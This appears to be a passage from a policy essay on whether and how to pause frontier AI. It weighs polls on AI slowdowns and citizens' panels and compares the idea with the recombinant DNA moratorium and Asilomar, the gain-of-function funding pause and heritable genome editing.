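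Offering a slowdown as an alternative to stopping has a bigger effect on poll results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds of Americans in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four options and found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would otherwise support a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one. The two polls are almost a year apart, but public concern is unlikely to have halved in a year that included the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

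Supporters of a moratorium and supporters of pacing can therefore each cite a poll in which the public agrees with them. Quinnipiac's is the better guide because its respondents could choose either option, as a government could. Its results suggest that more than three-quarters of Americans want AI companies to do less than they do now, but fewer than a third want them to stop.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress, even though the question presented rapid progress as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people like to say they are against being careful, so a question about giving up the American lead would have been a harder test of support for going slow.

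Poll results depend on region as well as wording. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Someone can be nervous about AI without wanting a pause, so this does not show how the world would vote on one. But if seats on a global panel were allocated by population, Asia would hold more than half, and the panel could well be less supportive of a moratorium than respondents to the American polls.

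Polls also don't measure how much people care. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey from May and June in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician who reads both figures may conclude that doing nothing would lose few votes.

The midterm elections that November gave a different impression. According to Krueger, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and the governor of Texas lost to a candidate who campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building them. He concludes that voters want to pause AI itself. They may, but people also oppose data centres because of their electricity bills. Still, these votes had consequences, unlike any poll or citizens' panel on AI so far.

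### Objections to asking the public

Whoever writes the question can strongly influence the answer. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten chose human oversight of AI (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026). The Institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertising for the same cause. Meta, which had the opposite interest, asked how its agents should be personal but not whether they should exist.

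Organisers of a citizens' panel can reduce this problem by having supporters and opponents of a pause approve the briefing together, and by letting members call their own witnesses and add questions. Pollsters can reduce it by varying the alternatives they offer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The institute is an advocacy group too, but a preference that survives several comparisons is harder to dismiss than one based on a single pair of statements.

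Another complaint is that ordinary people don't understand the technology, which would be a good reason not to ask them whether a compute threshold should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. Most people seem content to leave such matters to others. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, scientific organisations and government regulators were the public's top choices to determine how advanced AI develops, with AI companies in fourth place. But knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide how many years of medical progress are worth giving up to make a catastrophe less likely, and a panel can answer that question after a few days of preparation.

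Experts will give the panel very different estimates of the danger, and its members have no way to tell who is right. The panel could make its advice conditional, for example by supporting a five-year pause only if it would remove at least two percentage points of risk. Scientists would still have to estimate the reduction, but the panel would decide how much reduction is enough.

The world's public also has no authority over companies in California, but governments have some over companies that want to sell in their countries. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to license AI systems, make companies and executives liable for serious harm, and exclude firms that fail basic safety requirements. A government could promise to consider such measures if a global panel recommended them. A country with a large market could put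 real pressure on a company this way, while a small country would need partners. None of this would bind the United States, whose president rejects international governance of AI.

Consultation may still be mostly for show. A company can hold a forum, publish the results and improve its reputation, then do what it had already planned. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to such input was "very real", but that it was still working out how to bring the input into its system. Meta deserves some credit for letting Stanford publish the results in full, because outsiders can compare them with what the company later does.

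The best protection is a promise from the decision-maker before the panel meets. The decision-maker should name a decision that is still open, say when it will reply, and commit to explaining any refusal in public. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to improve its successors would suit this well, because nobody has settled how long the wait should last. After hearing from engineers, patients and rivals, a panel could recommend a number of days, and everyone could see whether Anthropic or the government adopted it.

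## What earlier moratoria and panels achieved

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing gain-of-function research and changes to inherited human genes among other examples. In both cases, scientists proposed a halt and an expert body together. Scientists first did this in 1974 over recombinant DNA, and the conference that followed at Asilomar, California, is still the best-known example of scientists restraining their own work.

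### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A younger colleague warned him that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules for such research, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to cut and join DNA. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

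Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in the journal *Science* on 26 July. The eleven signatories made three main requests:

- **A voluntary halt:** scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.
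- **A committee:** the NIH director should consider appointing advisers to study the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines.
- **A meeting:** scientists from all over the world should gather early in 1975 to discuss how to deal with the hazards.

They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The halt was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. It was a voluntary pause, though almost everyone calls it a moratorium. No government backed it, and there was no penalty for ignoring it.

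The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg and Maxine Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) both describe the pause as "universally observed". This is hard to verify, because nobody inspected laboratories and Berg and Singer had helped to organise the Asilomar conference. It is still believable, because the field was small and anyone who broke the pause would have had to keep quiet about a discovery in a profession that rewards being first. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

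Scientists didn't always keep such promises. Fredrickson mentions that around the same time, the NIH shared some potentially hazardous viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and that a number of them broke it.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Some 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Berg had the final say on the invitations. A few participants worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

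The scientists argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen to them in court if somebody fell ill, and Fredrickson thinks this strengthened their resolve to agree. The next morning an overwhelming majority supported a statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people voted against the full provisional statement, among them James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter.

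Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with air locks and compulsory showers. It also recommended using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

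The pause had lasted seven months for most of the work it covered. The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement for federally supported laboratories, so rules followed the pause without a gap. Full guidelines followed in mid-1976. For some experiments, they required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress never turned the guidelines into law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money.

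Even that didn't guarantee compliance. In 1977, San Francisco researchers racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, as evidence accumulated that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them. The guidelines have lasted for fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. The policy would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money.

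Cambridge, Massachusetts, did consult its residents. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council debated a total ban that would have applied to Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council asked the universities to suspend the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a board of residents from outside the field. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months and recommended early in 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the council made into a local law. The city chose the members rather than drawing them by lot, but they had more influence on an actual decision than any citizens' panel on AI has had so far.

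### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so scientists can study how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two teams made a deadly bird flu virus spread between ferrets, and flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. On 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air.

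The government could easily enforce the funding pause because it only had to refuse grants. The government merely encouraged researchers with existing or private funding to stop too. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause initially affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

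The expert body was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an existing federal committee. It had to advise on how to design a study of risks and benefits, and then recommend how the government should judge future proposals. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the study, according to NSABB minutes (2016). The firm was independent of the researchers, but the NIH, which funds much virus research, supervised its work. In May 2016 the NSABB's working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight.

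The board could not end the pause, which was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials had allowed six months for expert advice and three more for writing the policy, but each stage took about 19 months. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the same day that its parent department issued a review process for the riskiest work.

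CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that scientists were relieved, though some experts thought the policy left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous results responsibly. The new review process applied only to research expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced germ that was likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness. Hardly any work met this definition. The Congressional Research Service later found that reviewers had examined three projects and approved all of them. Two dated from before the pause, and the third switched to safer methods.

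The list may be short because few scientists wanted to do dangerous work, or because the definition missed some of it. In 2016 the NIH decided that a grant supporting coronavirus research in Wuhan fell outside the pause, and since the COVID-19 pandemic people have argued bitterly about whether that decision was right. A moratorium on models "more powerful than GPT-4" would lead to similar arguments over what it covered, with far more money at stake.

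The government later returned to a stricter approach. A broader oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It forbids federal funding for any research that has a substantial risk of making a germ more dangerous in one of seven ways and could do serious harm to society.

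The 2026 policy also creates an independent body to review borderline projects. It should normally give its advice within 90 days, but the funding agency makes the final decision. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal money for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, though institutions with federal grants must report such work every year. It also excludes most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new germs. ASM, the microbiologists' society, warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that stopping several broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

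The history partly supports both sides of the argument about whether temporary halts become permanent. The 2014 pause lasted more than three times as long as planned, but it did end. A tougher halt followed about seven years later, after a pandemic and a change of government.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to attempt this in a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The Statement on Superintelligence set two very similar conditions ten years later. Many countries had laws against heritable genome editing, and Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003.

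In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born the following year. He had worked largely in secret, though several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not alert the authorities. Chinese officials stopped his work, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm did not prevent the births, but the punishment showed that breaking it could bring serious penalties.

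Eighteen scientists and ethicists responded in *Nature* in March 2019, including Eric Lander, the gene-editing pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and Berg. They wanted governments to commit voluntarily to a global moratorium, perhaps for five years, during which nobody would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, examined the case for it openly and found broad agreement among its people. Laboratory studies could continue, as could treatments that don't affect a patient's descendants. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, preferred a more flexible approach rather than a moratorium.

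Governments never agreed to the proposal, but two expert bodies considered the subject. One, an international commission convened by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society, advised in September 2020 against any attempt at pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. Even then, it recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both.

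The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its own committee shortly after the twins' birth. In July 2019, while a Russian scientist was openly considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, the head of the WHO asked regulators in every country not to allow further work until they had properly considered its implications. The request had no legal force, but there is no sign that the Russian scientist went ahead. The committee's final reports in 2021 recommended a registry of research and a way to report illegal or unsafe work, which might have helped the people who knew about He's plans.

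This halt was never formally declared or ended. It still rests on national laws, the WHO's advice and scientists' disapproval. The experts described what safe editing would require, but no one has established whether there is a societal consensus. In 2020 the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed in *Science* that a global citizens' assembly of at least 100 people deliberate on genome editing. Australia and Britain have held small national juries, but the global assembly does not appear to have met.

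### Five comparisons with AI

Frontier AI is easier to restrain than these technologies in some respects and much harder in others.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain of function, 2014 | Heritable editing, 2019 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small research field, mostly in the US and Europe | 18 US-funded projects, plus work funded by others | Potentially many fertility clinics | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese |
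| Cost of entry | An ordinary biology laboratory | A high-security laboratory | A clinic and some skilled staff | Billions of dollars in chips |
| Visibility of the work | Low, until publication | Fairly high, through grant applications | Very low, until a birth | High for large data centres, low for what happens inside |
| Commercial stakes | Small, but growing quickly | Small | Small | Enormous |
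| Understanding of the danger | Poor at first, good within a few years | The harm was clear, its likelihood disputed | Good for medical risks, disputed for social ones | Partial, with wide disagreement about catastrophe |

AI is easier to police than genetic research because there are few frontier developers and their costs are high. Chips for the trillion-parameter training run described earlier would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small laboratory and a clinic. Governments could also track large stocks of chips in a way that nobody can track bacteria or embryos. These advantages would shrink during a long halt as training became more efficient.

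Commercial stakes are the biggest difference. When Berg's group published its letter, nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique, and in 1976 Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. A letter sent a few years later would probably have met much stronger resistance. AI campaigners have to persuade companies that are already selling the technology and raising huge sums from investors. The US government also can't control those companies by withholding research grants, which was its main power over biologists in both 1976 and 2014.

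Fredrickson writes that at Asilomar, the experiments that might be hazardous were also the ones that would eventually show whether they were. Belrose similarly argues that AI safety research needs capable models to study. The biologists resumed their work inside strong containment and loosened it as they learned more. The same approach could work for AI if the containment holds. OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, which showed that software, like germs, can escape from a laboratory.

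### Asilomar as an argument

Supporters of an AI pause see Asilomar as proof that scientists can stop before anyone gets hurt without ruining their field. The Future of Life Institute held a 2017 meeting on AI at the same conference centre, where participants drew up principles. After the 2023 letter, the institute argued in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) that nuclear and biological rules had averted major risks "without stifling the innovative spirit". Biology did flourish, and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. He believed that the scientists' openness had won them the public's trust.

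In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the gain-of-function pause and several laboratory accidents seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but argue that the early history of the NIH guidelines shows self-regulation is feasible.

The feared hazards never appeared, so the pause may have prevented nothing. Watson came to call it "a silly emotional response", according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the conference in hindsight, and he is right about the decision to pause, since nobody in 1974 could rule the hazards out. But Asilomar isn't evidence that a pause protects people from a real danger, because the hazards turned out to be very small.

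Berg gives the best reasons to doubt that Asilomar could work for AI. He thought it succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm, acted quickly and reached agreement before an entrenched opposition formed. He expected a similar conference to fail on subjects "beset with economic self-interest" or deep conflicts of values. He was writing about stem cells and genetically modified crops, but the description fits AI well. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* raised the alarm about their own work, which is perhaps the closest AI has come to the Berg letter. But they did so after years of argument and did not promise to stop anything.

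The 1974 pause was also much narrower than the AI moratoria that people now cite it to support. It covered two types of experiment for seven months and did not affect most of biology. It was closer to OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training than to a treaty that might last for decades, although in 1974 rival laboratories stopped together.

The Asilomar organisers kept their agenda narrow too. Berg and Singer say they deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. This helped them agree in four days. A similar conference on AI might well settle how to isolate a dangerous test, but it would have to leave out the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence.
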